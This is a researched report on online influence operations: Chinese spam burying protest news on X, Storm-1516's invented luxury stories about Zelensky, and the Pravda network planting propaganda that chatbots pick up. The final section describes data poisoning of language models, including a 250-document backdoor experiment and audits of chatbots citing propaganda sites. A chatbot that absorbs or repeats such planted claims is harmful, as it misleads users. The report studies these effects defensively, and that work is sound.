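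*Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, by Thomas, Grier and Paxson, examines a 2011 attack on Twitter after Russia's disputed parliamentary election had brought protesters to Triumfalnaya Square in Moscow. Over two days, 25,860 fake accounts sent 440,793 tweets under 20 hashtags that people were using to discuss the election and the protests, including the name of the square. Many of the tweets were gibberish, mixed with partisan jeers. Nobody identified the sender, but the attack clearly targeted political discussion. casilli.fr's *Spamming social media to mute political dissent* (2013) describes research comparing five such campaigns in four countries.

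The commercial explanation for 2022 is better supported, mainly because the spam also covered foreign cities and continued after the protests faded. Evidence that the accounts were new or had long been dormant doesn't favor either explanation, since commercial spammers constantly replace banned accounts and buy old ones. A smaller government operation could still be hidden in the same data. Linvill suspected there was one but said it was really hard to separate from the rest of the spam.

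### A market in ready-made accounts

Spam was still filling Chinese-language search results on X in 2024. On 13 May, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation published a story about a Chinese spy who had worked in Australia. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* reports that people who searched X for "Australia" in Chinese that day found spambots instead of reactions to the story. The bots mostly advertised sports betting and used the names of countries and cities with popular teams. Their links led to what seemed to be working gambling sites. The researchers collected more than 1,000 of the accounts and believed the true number was far higher.

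Several businesses seemed to be involved, because accounts that advertised betting never advertised sex, and vice versa. All the accounts active in May had been created in April. DFRLab inferred that operators let new accounts age for a few weeks to make a ban less likely, then switched to a new batch once X had removed the old one.

DFRLab also found sellers offering accounts for less than fifty cents each. According to one seller's own figures, it sold 9,000 Twitter accounts between February 2023 and May 2024, while its stock grew from about 1,400 to 44,000. The seller cut its prices at one point to clear stock. If the figures are accurate, spammers had no shortage of accounts to buy.

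Governments can buy accounts in the same market as spammers. In mid-2024 a network of bots sent death threats and degrading cartoons to Vicky Xu, a journalist who had led a report on forced labor in Xinjiang. Several of the bots appear to have accidentally posted a link to the site that sold the accounts. DFRLab thinks the Chinese state was probably behind the harassment, which would mean that it bought from the same dealers as the spammers. If so, researchers cannot tell from an account's age, naming pattern or origin whether a casino or a government is using it.

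### X's statements in 2026

On 30 January 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, accused the Chinese government of flooding X's search results "with porn whenever there is political unrest" to stop its citizens from following events in real time. Asked how this could continue after X had tightened registration, Bier said China had 5 to 10 million accounts opened before the change. Bier had joined X in July 2025 and was leaving by August 2026, according to *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (Bell, 2026).

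The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* (2026) points out that X released no data to support Bier's statement, named no accounts and did not explain how it had arrived at the number. X may well know more than outsiders do, since it can see where and how accounts log in. But Bier's statement does not address the evidence that the spam runs all year and covers foreign cities, and the upper estimate is twice the lower one.

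A feature that X introduced in 2025 might help to check the claim. It shows the country where an account is based, and genuine users in China normally appear to be somewhere else because they connect through a VPN. Domino Theory, a news site, found accounts that X lists as based in China, which suggests that the authorities let them through the national firewall. These accounts mostly repeated party messages, which is unsurprising because Domino Theory searched for political subjects. Nobody has published the same check for the accounts that post pornography.

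On 27 August X announced it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, which would be between 2% and 4% of the pool that Bier described. It said 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). X did not say what the rest were doing (Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*), so it is unclear whether any of them flood searches.

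The 200 accounts got the attention, including from Axios, whose headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) treats an attempt to influence people as a success. Stan (2026), in *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, reports on Linvill's search for the posts. X's screenshots showed an obscure hashtag, #capacityauction, which OpenAI had already linked to the operation in June. A search for it in Clemson's data from suspended X accounts returned 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 accounts had received no engagement. X had probably suspended them before anyone followed them, and Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts. X's announcement about the accounts had 3.2 million views within days.

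Linvill's 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200, so the rest may have done better, but probably not by much, given how similar networks have performed. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, describes six networks that Twitter traced to China and Iran before the 2022 American midterm elections. They produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes.

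### Why volume works in search and fails in feeds

Matsakis reviewed hundreds of the accounts that flooded search results for Beijing with ads, and most had no followers. They didn't need any, because a list of the newest posts puts every new post at the top for a moment, however unpopular the account. How well the spam hides genuine posts depends only on how much of the list is spam.

For spam to make up 95% of posts, spammers have to write 19 posts for every genuine one. If people write ten genuine posts a minute about Beijing, the spammers need 190 a minute, which 3,800 accounts can supply if each posts 72 times a day. At the price DFRLab reported, less than fifty cents per account, those accounts would cost under $1,900.

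The main feed works differently because the platform fills it with posts from accounts the reader follows and posts that other people have already responded to. A post from an account without followers starts with no readers, however many similar posts there are. Someone would practically have had to search for #capacityauction to see the data-center posts. Their authors wanted people to read and believe them, so the lack of engagement shows that the posts failed. Engagement would be a misleading measure for the escort advertisements, which filled the search results whether or not anyone liked them.

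Spammers can get around this by replying to accounts that already have an audience. In 2023 X began placing replies from paying subscribers above other replies. Spambots with paid subscriptions then filled the replies to popular posts with sexual advertisements. According to DFRLab, three prominent Chinese-language bloggers told Voice of America that the spam had made people less willing to join discussions.

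### "Cyber special operations"

Better evidence of deliberate flooding by the Chinese state comes from OpenAI, which banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement and described the case in February 2026. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to the reports, 300 operators were at work in the user's province, and there were similar teams elsewhere. The reports listed over 100 tactics, including filling conversations critical of the Communist Party with irrelevant posts. The user claimed that provincial teams had also experimented with Chinese open-weight models on their own computers.

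Many of the tactics targeted individuals. Operators said they had posted abuse under the tweets of the dissident Hui Bo until Hui argued back, then filed thousands of complaints to X about Hui's replies. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that copied Hui's name and picture, so that anyone searching for the real account would find a fake. OpenAI could not confirm who had sent the complaints. But when it checked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for the name returned imitations instead of the real account.

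Search results for a person's name are much easier to bury than results for Beijing, because so few accounts match the name. A few dozen fake accounts are enough for a person, while a city takes thousands. Operators can also create the fakes before a dissident joins a platform. On Bluesky, a smaller platform, OpenAI found five accounts imitating Hui, all created on the same day in December 2024. The user's reports described such accounts as a way to pre-empt dissidents who might move there.

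The complaints exploit a different limit, the platform's capacity to review them. If a company automatically suspends accounts after enough complaints, a team of 300 people can silence someone without posting anything publicly. Operators said they had even forged documents from an American county court to get an account removed, though they hadn't carried that attempt through.

These claims come from one user's reports to superiors, who presumably wanted to hear about success. Some of the figures are unflattering, which makes them more believable. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI found that the accounts of Hui and two other targets were still active at the end of November 2025, though the user also claimed that some dissidents had given up after harassment online and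 offline. Like the program behind the estimated 448 million domestic posts a year, this one relies on people with quotas to report, but it attacks named critics, which the Zhanggong commenters almost never did.

### Account and search defenses

Tighter registration does little about accounts that already exist. Bier attributed the flooding to accounts created before the new rules. DFRLab found in 2024 that phone checks didn't stop account dealers either, since they could buy SIM cards on Telegram and pass login codes to their customers.

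An account's cost per post is its price divided by the number of posts it makes before the platform bans it. An account that costs fifty cents, posts 72 times a day and lasts ten days costs about 0.07 cents a post. If stricter registration raised the price to $5, each post would still cost only 0.7 cents. Banning the fifty-cent account after one day would also raise the cost tenfold, and doing both would raise it to about seven cents. That might deter a betting site, but probably not a government.

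Identity checks also have drawbacks for genuine users. Matsakis cites a Wall Street Journal report that China has imprisoned more than 50 people for posts on Twitter and other foreign platforms, so someone filming a protest has good reason not to give a phone number.

Platforms can suspend dormant accounts before anyone uses them. Thomas and colleagues worked out the naming patterns that one group of account sellers used in 2011 and found 975,283 accounts that matched. About 80% of these had no tweets, friends or followers months after they were created, and Twitter had suspended only 20% of all the matching accounts. In a hand check of 150 matches, 4% were genuine. At that rate, banning every match would remove about 39,000 genuine accounts.

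During a protest, real people who have only ever read Twitter also begin to post. It would therefore be safer for X to let revived accounts post normally, but keep those that post at a machine's pace out of search results for a few days. X could do this without knowing whether a casino or a ministry was responsible. Account age alone is a poor test, because dealers can wait longer.

Ranking search results by relevance reduced spam in 2011. Twitter's default search, which favored popular posts and posts from accounts close to the searcher's network, returned 53% fewer spam tweets than searches that listed the newest posts first, and 64% fewer among the top five results. Of the searches that Thomas and colleagues examined, about 1.1 million used the default and 233,000 used the newest-first list.

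In 2022 this protection failed for Chinese-language searches. Thiel found the advertisements in the ranked "Top" tab as well as in "Latest", and DFRLab saw them among the top results in 2024. Twitter could have moved news of the protests higher by giving more weight to retweets from established accounts, because city spammers mentioned other accounts but did not retweet, and most retweeted posts were legitimate. Attackers would respond by retweeting one another. The 2011 bots had already followed each other in large numbers, possibly for this purpose.

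Heavy ranking can bury eyewitness posts in a crisis, because an eyewitness with a new account and no followers looks much like a bot. A platform could instead limit spam by keeping the newest-first list but allowing each advertiser only one place in it. Language models make it harder to identify an advertiser's posts by comparing their wording. However, an advertiser has to include contact details, and many of the 2022 accounts shared the same Telegram contacts. A filter that groups posts by contact address would catch them however varied the text was. It would miss a censor, who has nothing to sell and can leave the address out.

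A platform's response to spam also depends on its staff. Twitter employees knew about the spam by midday on 27 November, and protest news was visible again that night, though the Washington Post does not establish that their work was the reason. By then the company had shrunk from about 7,500 people to 2,000 under its new owner, Elon Musk, and all its specialists in Chinese influence operations had resigned. The problem predated the cuts, however. Researchers who compared search results from before and after Musk's takeover told NPR that spam accounts were already the largest group beforehand.

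### What outsiders can no longer check

Thiel argues that the only reliable way to compare spam over time is to record posts as they appear, using search terms chosen in advance. None of the studies of the 2022 flood did this. A platform could do it at little cost by saving a random sample of its search results every hour, before its moderators act, and giving researchers access. Researchers could then see whether spam rises during unrest, though they would also need login records to identify who sends it.

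Before Musk bought Twitter, the company regularly gave researchers the contents of networks it had removed. It released the last six datasets on 26 October 2022, the day before the sale. DiResta has a stake in defending this research because she worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. But the practical argument for sharing data is sound, because the platform can see login records and outsiders can follow an operation across several platforms. Outside researchers also sometimes found that an alarming network had reached nobody.

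X now chooses what to disclose. Linvill could check its August announcement only because Clemson had kept its own copies of suspended accounts and a screenshot happened to show a rare hashtag. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risk of organized manipulation on its service. X has published such assessments, but according to The Strategist it has released nothing to support Bier's figure of 5 to 10 million accounts.

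## False stories about Zelensky and their share of the conversation on X

The spam of 2022 hid real events from people who searched for them, while Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind DCWeekly, gets people on X talking about events that never happened. Many of its stories falsely accuse Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife, Olena Zelenska, of spending Western aid money on yachts, villas or jewelry. Researchers at Clemson University measured 11 of these stories and found that, on average, each accounted for about 8% of posts about Zelensky in the week after its release. This is one of the few direct measurements of distraction by an influence operation, but it doesn't show how many people believed the stories or whether any government changed its policy.

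### The campaign

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, attributes 77 operations between August 2023 and March 2025 to Storm-1516. It thinks the main aim is to discredit the Ukrainian government so that Western countries stop sending aid. It counts 14 operations about supposed luxury purchases by Zelensky and those close to him, including a hotel in the ski resort of Courchevel, the singer Sting's villa in Tuscany and Adolf Hitler's mountain retreat.

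Some stories included true details. The yacht story named two brothers with real ties to Zelensky, according to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that had reported those ties in the Pandora Papers, its investigation of offshore finance.

VIGINUM confirmed the involvement of John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia, and of people close to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late businessman behind the Internet Research Agency. It also investigated a possible Russian military intelligence officer whom others had publicly accused of financing and coordinating the campaign. Dougan says he has never heard of Storm-1516 and denies any link to the Russian government (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026, *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*).

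### How the Cartier story spread

*Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) traces one story from its first appearance. It divides narrative laundering into three stages, as investigators do with money laundering. Placement is publishing the story somewhere that hides its author, layering is moving it to sources that look more credible, and integration is real people repeating it on their own.

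On 30 September 2023 a YouTube account with no other posts uploaded a video of a woman who said she had been an intern at Cartier in New York. She claimed Zelenska had spent $1.1 million there and got her fired, and she briefly showed a receipt. On 2 October a news site in Burkina Faso reported the story, and at least four other African sites followed within hours. One of them, the Nigerian newspaper The Nation, listed its article among sponsored content, which suggests that somebody had paid for it. More than three dozen Russian outlets then ran the story, citing The Nation.

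On 3 October an X account called Woke Martin, whose 306 followers were all empty accounts, mentioned the story roughly a dozen times in replies to right-leaning influencers. The next day, one of those influencers posted a thread about it that drew nearly 750,000 views. Within days, people had shared the story in English on X well over 20,000 times. On 7 October the Italian news site Open identified the woman as a student and salon manager in Saint Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier.

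Later videos contained fewer clues for investigators. Lawfare described one that appeared shortly before the 2024 American election, in which the men wore masks and uniforms without unit markings and the background had no landmarks.

Some stories had sequels. In August 2023 a supposed journalist claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property at an Egyptian resort. That December a man posing as the journalist's brother accused Ukrainian intelligence of murdering the journalist over the claim. Egyptian newspapers, which the operators had probably paid, printed the accusation, and Egypt's interior ministry denied it.

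Storm-1516 mostly relies on influencers to spread its stories. VIGINUM found that the operators sometimes published a story from a throwaway account, then paid people with large followings to share it. In a 2024 CNN report, a pro-Trump influencer said a Russian agent had paid $100 for posting a fake video about voter fraud. Paying for an audience makes sense because an operation's own accounts rarely attract one. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026) examined 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns and found that the campaigns' own amplification accounted for between 0.1% and 5.3% of the reach of their most successful posts.

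Huet and colleagues describe two false stories that show how much audience matters. Invented emails linking French president Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein drew 20.4 million views across 38,000 posts on X, or about 540 per post. A story that German chancellor Friedrich Merz had injured an airport worker while piloting a plane drew 7.8 million views across 1,410 posts, mainly on X and Telegram, or about 5,500 per post.

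### Counting posts about yachts and jewelry

Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, studied the 18 months from July 2023 to December 2024. They took the 11 known stories from that period in which the Zelenskys bought something extravagant. Each story had keywords, such as "Cartier" or "Bugatti", that people had rarely used with Zelensky's name and could hardly avoid when discussing the story. A commercial monitoring tool counted the posts, and the researchers calculated

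story's share = posts naming Zelensky and the story's keywords ÷ all posts naming Zelensky

for the four weeks before release, the week beginning on the release date and the four weeks after that. They compared each story with its own earlier level and averaged the changes. They did the same for Google searches, using the relative scores that Google Trends publishes.

A third measure covered corruption in general. GPT-4o mini, a language model, sorted 40,000 randomly chosen posts about Zelensky into those that accused him of corruption or implied it, those that debunked such accusations, and those that did neither.

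| Time | Posts on X with the story's keywords | Posts on X alleging corruption | Google searches with the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share before release | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Change in the week of release | +7.6 points | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| 1 week later | +0.9 | −0.6* | +2.5 |
| 2 weeks later | +1.6* | −0.6* | +0.8 |
| 3 weeks later | +0.3* | +2.0* | +0.4* |
| 4 weeks later | +0.3* | +0.7* | +0.3* |

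*The researchers could not distinguish this change from zero.

People posted about Zelensky roughly 75,000 times a day on average, so 7.6% of a typical week's posts is about 40,000. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that any marketing company would celebrate such a share.

The effect on X had mostly faded after a week, and Storm-1516 compensated by releasing more stories. VIGINUM lists at least 65, on all subjects, for those 78 weeks. Warren and colleagues estimate that the 11 luxury stories alone raised the share of talk about corruption by about a tenth over the whole period. An increase of 6.8 percentage points in 11 of the 78 weeks averages about one point over the full period, on a base of roughly 10%.

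### What the 8% includes

The keyword count includes posts that mock or debunk a story, because "Zelensky did not buy a Bugatti" contains the word "Bugatti". The corruption measure is a better guide to what people were saying, and it rose almost as much as the keyword count. It would hardly have moved if most posts had been corrections, so much of the new talk probably repeated the accusation.

On 299 posts that two people also coded, the language model found only 58% of the accusations, and 13% of the posts it labeled as accusations were not. If those rates held for the whole sample, about 15% of posts alleged corruption, rather than the 10% measured. The model was given only the text, without images, links or earlier posts in the thread, so it could easily misread sarcasm. It may also have been better at recognizing a story about a yacht than a complaint about army contracts, which would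 exaggerate the rise after a release.

The corruption measure is also more easily distorted by coincidence. Thousands of people would have little other reason to start mentioning Zelensky and Cartier together, but accusations of corruption were common before these stories and sometimes jumped when Storm-1516 had released nothing on the subject. If a release were timed to coincide with a real scandal or a debate about aid, posts prompted by the news would be counted as an effect of the release.

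A false story's share of the conversation also depends on how many other posts there are about Zelensky. The daily total ranged from about 15,000 on the quietest days to 570,000 during his visit to Washington in September 2024. If there were 1,500 posts a day about a yacht, they would make up 10% of the conversation on a quiet day and 0.3% on the busiest.

The choice of stories probably pushes the average up. Linvill said researchers had documented this group very well, and a story that nobody shared is less likely to be documented. The 11 stories are only 17% of the campaign's known output in the period. Warren and colleagues suggest that Storm-1516 influenced 7% to 10% of discussion on all its chosen topics, but this assumes the other 54 stories did equally well, which nobody has measured.

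Fake accounts are less of a concern for these stories, because the results were similar or stronger when the researchers removed posts from the fifth of users with the fewest followers. The rise in Google searches also suggests that real people were curious, though a search is as likely to come from a doubter as from a believer. These findings may not apply to later stories, since Huet and colleagues describe bot accounts as part of the campaign's usual method.

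### Attention without belief

None of these measures shows that anyone believed a story. Warren and colleagues argue that steering the conversation may itself be the goal. Politicians pay attention to what their supporters discuss, and Warren and colleagues cite research on Twitter that found legislators follow the public's choice of topics more than they set it. If a legislator's supporters seem to be talking about Ukrainian corruption, the legislator may turn against aid even if no voter has changed sides.

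Some politicians repeated the stories. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, shared the yacht story soon after its release and called aid to Ukraine corrupt. JD Vance also repeated one of the campaign's stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). But both had opposed aid before the campaign began, so these cases show at most that the stories gave opponents of aid something new to say, not that they changed anyone's position.

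The best evidence against an effect on voters comes from the Internet Research Agency's campaign in 2016. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times that year and collected the posts in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One percent of users received 70% of the Russian posts, and strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents.

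People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move toward Donald Trump on eight policy issues or come to see the candidates as further apart. The estimated effect on voting was 0.18 percentage points against Trump, with a 90% range from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 in his favor. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, so the result doesn't quite rule out that the posts changed the outcome in the closest state, but Clinton would have needed to flip several states to win the election. The data are observational, and the people with the heaviest exposure were mostly committed Republicans, so the posts could hardly have moved them further.

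Warren and colleagues object that such comparisons miss indirect effects. If a false story reaches almost everyone, but some people see the original post and the rest hear about it from a friend, the two groups will hold similar opinions even if the story has influenced both. This is a good reason not to treat the 2016 result as proof that influence operations do nothing, but it isn't evidence that indirect effects exist. Eady and colleagues also captured part of the indirect spread, since most of the Russian posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts those people followed.

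The two studies are compatible, because a campaign can change what people discuss without changing how they vote. It is less certain that the sponsors get anything useful from this. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) argues that if researchers cannot tell how propaganda affects people, foreign governments probably can't either. A share of the conversation is still an attractive number to report to a superior, as the daily post counts were in Zhanggong.

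### What AI adds

AI saves Storm-1516 very little work in writing the stories, because one person could easily write one a week. A story also needs a witness, some evidence and somewhere to appear, and AI can help with each. The Cartier video used a real person, but the SGDSN found that Storm-1516 uses deepfake videos and cloned voices as well as amateur actors. According to *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025), Storm-1516 originated 24 false claims about the war in 2025, while the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik together spread 15.

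AI-written text was most useful for making fake news sites look active, including DCWeekly, which carried the Cartier story. Until mid-2025 the operators mainly used AI-powered sites that resembled local newspapers. Since July 2025 they have repeatedly copied the names and logos of real outlets and used real journalists' bylines, according to Huet and colleagues. They apparently found a real outlet's reputation more useful than a large archive of filler.

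Translation may be the other advantage. DFRLab's *Russia banned Armenian tomatoes. A fake Politico story blamed Europe* (2026) describes an invented story that coordinated actors spread in 18 languages within 29 hours. A model can translate an article into 18 languages in minutes, but the campaign still needed accounts with readers in each language.

### Exposure, debunking and paid influencers

Nearly every story in the Clemson study was fact-checked, often promptly, but the stories spread anyway. Mainstream media were checking the Cartier story by 5 October 2023, a day after large numbers of real users began sharing it. Fact-checking may still have helped, since nobody knows how far the stories would have spread without it. They faded quickly, which could be partly because of the fact-checks or simply because people lost interest. Alethea's *AI Risk Management Platform Uncovers Russian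 Influence Operation* credits rapid pushback from credible voices with helping to blunt one story, but Alethea sells monitoring software, and a single case without a comparison is weak evidence.

Exposing the campaign as a whole hasn't deterred it either. In May 2025 the French government publicly blamed Russia for the 77 operations (French Foreign Ministry, *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries*, 2025). Huet and colleagues counted 12 false claims about France and Germany in the first half of that year and 18 in the second.

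Investigators might do better by finding the fake sites before their stories spread. On 19 June 2024, 11 days before the first round of a parliamentary election, operators registered a web address for a copy of the website of Macron's coalition, which they used to offer voters €100 for their support. VIGINUM linked the site to the network through its web hosting. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) used similar website forensics on 45 campaigns against Armenia. Adding a browser warning or suspending the web address before a story spreads would not publicize it.

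Debunking can help a campaign that wants attention. Egypt's denial of the murder story gave its inventors an official statement to report on. On X, fact-checks added little to the volume. Posts debunking claims that Zelensky was corrupt made up less than 0.4% of posts about him over the 18 months. Even if all of them had appeared in the 11 release weeks, and those weeks had a typical number of posts, they would have been under 3% of posts about him in those weeks, well below the 7.6-point rise in the share of posts with the keywords. This calculation counts posts, not views, so a denial from a president or a television channel could still introduce a story to millions of people.

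Warren and colleagues also report that posts alleging corruption outnumbered debunks by more than 27 to 1. That ratio includes every accusation of corruption, many of them unrelated to Storm-1516, so it doesn't measure how often people corrected the invented stories.

Officials can reduce the risk of spreading a false story by staying silent while it circulates only among accounts that already support Russia. Fact-checkers can publish sooner if they write for people who search. Anyone who types "Zelensky Cartier" into Google has already heard the story, so a correction at the top of the results informs them without spreading the claim. Until somebody publishes a correction, a search for an invented purchase is also likely to return little reliable information, a gap known as a data void. Nearly two-fifths of the extra search interest came after the first week, when X users had mostly stopped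 discussing the story.

Paid influencers are a more promising target than the stories, because a few accounts spread much of the content. *Russia Weaponization of Canada's Far Right and Far Left* found that far fewer than 1% of accounts drove much of the pro-Russian traffic in Canada. It also classed 83.4% of the accounts that amplified this traffic as "average Canadians" because they had fewer followers than the network's average. That label means little, since a few very large accounts raise the average above what most users have.

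Many influential accounts post pro-Russian stories because they agree with them, and a platform that removed these posts would be punishing an opinion. Payment makes a post deceptive, but platforms usually cannot see it. Banning influencers one at a time would also achieve little if a post costs $100, because the campaign could pay ten influencers for each of its 65 stories for $65,000.

Legal penalties for hiding a foreign payment would put the risk on the influencer, who could lose their reputation and audience. The European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025, but sanctions threaten someone living in Russia less than they would an influencer in Paris or Florida. The disclosure would have to appear in the post itself, because people who followed a link from X to The Nation's Cartier article could not see that the newspaper had listed it as sponsored.

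## Mass-produced propaganda sites and the answers chatbots give

Storm-1516 pays influencers because a false story has no effect until people see it. Another pro-Russian operation, the Pravda network, publishes millions of articles on websites that hardly anyone visits. Those articles could still influence people if search engines and chatbots use them to answer questions. Roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), and search engines often put an AI-written summary above their links. Planted text gets into some of these answers, mainly when people ask about obscure or very recent claims that no reliable publisher has covered. The measured rate depends heavily on which questions researchers ask.

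### Millions of articles and few readers

VIGINUM, the French agency that also investigated Storm-1516, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. A year later it had about 150 sites, around 40 of them in Russian with web addresses that referred to Ukrainian regions, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). By 2026 it had nearly 300, according to Decode39. The operators copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and write almost nothing themselves.

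The usual estimate is that the sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 66 per site per day. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, suggested in February 2025 that the network's real target was AI models, because it published so much for so few human readers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means planting text for language models to absorb. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, treat this aim as confirmed in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They quote John Mark Dougan, the former American police officer involved in Storm-1516, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI."

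Dougan's remark shows that Russian propagandists had thought of the idea, but not that the Pravda network's operators were acting on it. They may instead publish so much because a sponsor pays them by volume. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Training data and live search

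A planted claim can reach a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. In training, the model learns from a huge collection of web pages and may retain the claim if it appears in them. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web when somebody asks a question and writes its answer from a few of the pages it finds. A company can stop retrieval from a site by blocking the site, but to remove a claim the model learned in training, it has to train the model further or replace it.

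Propaganda does get into training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. By November 2025 it held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network, up from 37 a year earlier. One monthly release of the archive contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had been in a single release, they would have made up about one page in 50,000.

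DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had absorbed the Pravda pages, because the open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained only on text up to December 2023. Instead, it gave the model the openings of older propaganda articles and checked whether it produced the rest. The model completed a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. It failed to reproduce anything from a different Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that campaign's pages. Being in the archive therefore doesn't guarantee that a page will be absorbed by a model. A model that can complete an article also won't necessarily endorse it when somebody asks a question.

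DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents compromised models of up to 13 billion parameters. But those documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a secret phrase, a behavior that no other text contradicted. Changing a model's answers about a war that many other pages describe should be much harder.

The best evidence that propaganda in training data affects chatbots' answers comes from a study of Chinese state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a public training collection matched text the state had scripted or curated. The share was 24% among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained an open-weight model further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government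 answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese.

Commercial models also answered more favorably about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models asked in a country's own language gave more flattering answers about its government where the press was less free. These are correlations, but the training experiment gives them a plausible cause. But that experiment concerns a government that controls much of what people can publish in its main language, and the Pravda network has no such control over English. The experiment also suggests that further training can shift a model's answers, so DFRLab's view that only a complete retraining could fix a poisoned model is probably too pessimistic.

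### Why the audits disagree

The evidence for retrieval is more direct, because a chatbot that searches the web usually lists its sources. Researchers ask chatbots about false stories and record the responses.

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Seven of the ten cited the network's articles directly, according to Nukta. Alyukov's group criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting some answers as repeating a story when they had flagged it as disinformation. In a similar audit in 2024, according to Axios, NewsGuard asked about each story in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and an open request to write disinformation. Responses to the last request show whether a chatbot refuses to write disinformation,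 but they are little evidence of what an ordinary reader would see.

In April 2025 Alyukov's group asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 yes-or-no questions eight times each. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other answers that cited Pravda treated the claim with caution, but about ten presented it as part of "conflicting reports".

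Whether the chatbots cited Pravda depended on the question. Three questions covered widely reported subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. All 34 citations came from the ten narrower questions, such as whether Zelensky had bought Hitler's mountain retreat or whether the Pentagon supervised 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia. Copilot accounted for 28 of the citations, so it cited Pravda in 35% of its answers to the narrow questions. A test could therefore have found an alarming problem or none at all, depending on which chatbots and questions it included.

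Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the likely cause was data voids, or gaps in reliable coverage. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, had made a similar argument in 2024 in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, writing that sources of misinformation are often the only news available to AI models. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often this happens and whether Russia is doing it on purpose.

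Pravda pages don't explain every false answer in the study. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. It may have used other unreliable pages or guessed. An audit that measures the network's influence by counting false answers will therefore overstate it.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes 300 answers from four chatbots to questions about the war, asked in five languages. Nearly 18% cited a source linked to the Russian state, a broad category that included official channels, RT and Sputnik as well as covert sites. Only two links led to the Pravda network. Citing a source also doesn't mean endorsing it, since an accurate answer about Russia's position may need to cite a Russian ministry.

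A third of these questions were neutral, a third were biased, and a third demanded evidence for a fixed view, such as sources on Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. The rates were 11%, 18% and 24% respectively. Nobody outside the companies knows the real mix of questions, but if 90% were neutral and the rest were split equally between the other two groups, the overall rate would be 12%.

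The results also depend on whether researchers count sources or chats. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) found that about 2% of the credibility-rated sources GPT-5 cited were unreliable. But GPT-5 cited 20 sources per chat on average, and 15% of its chats included a disinformation source.

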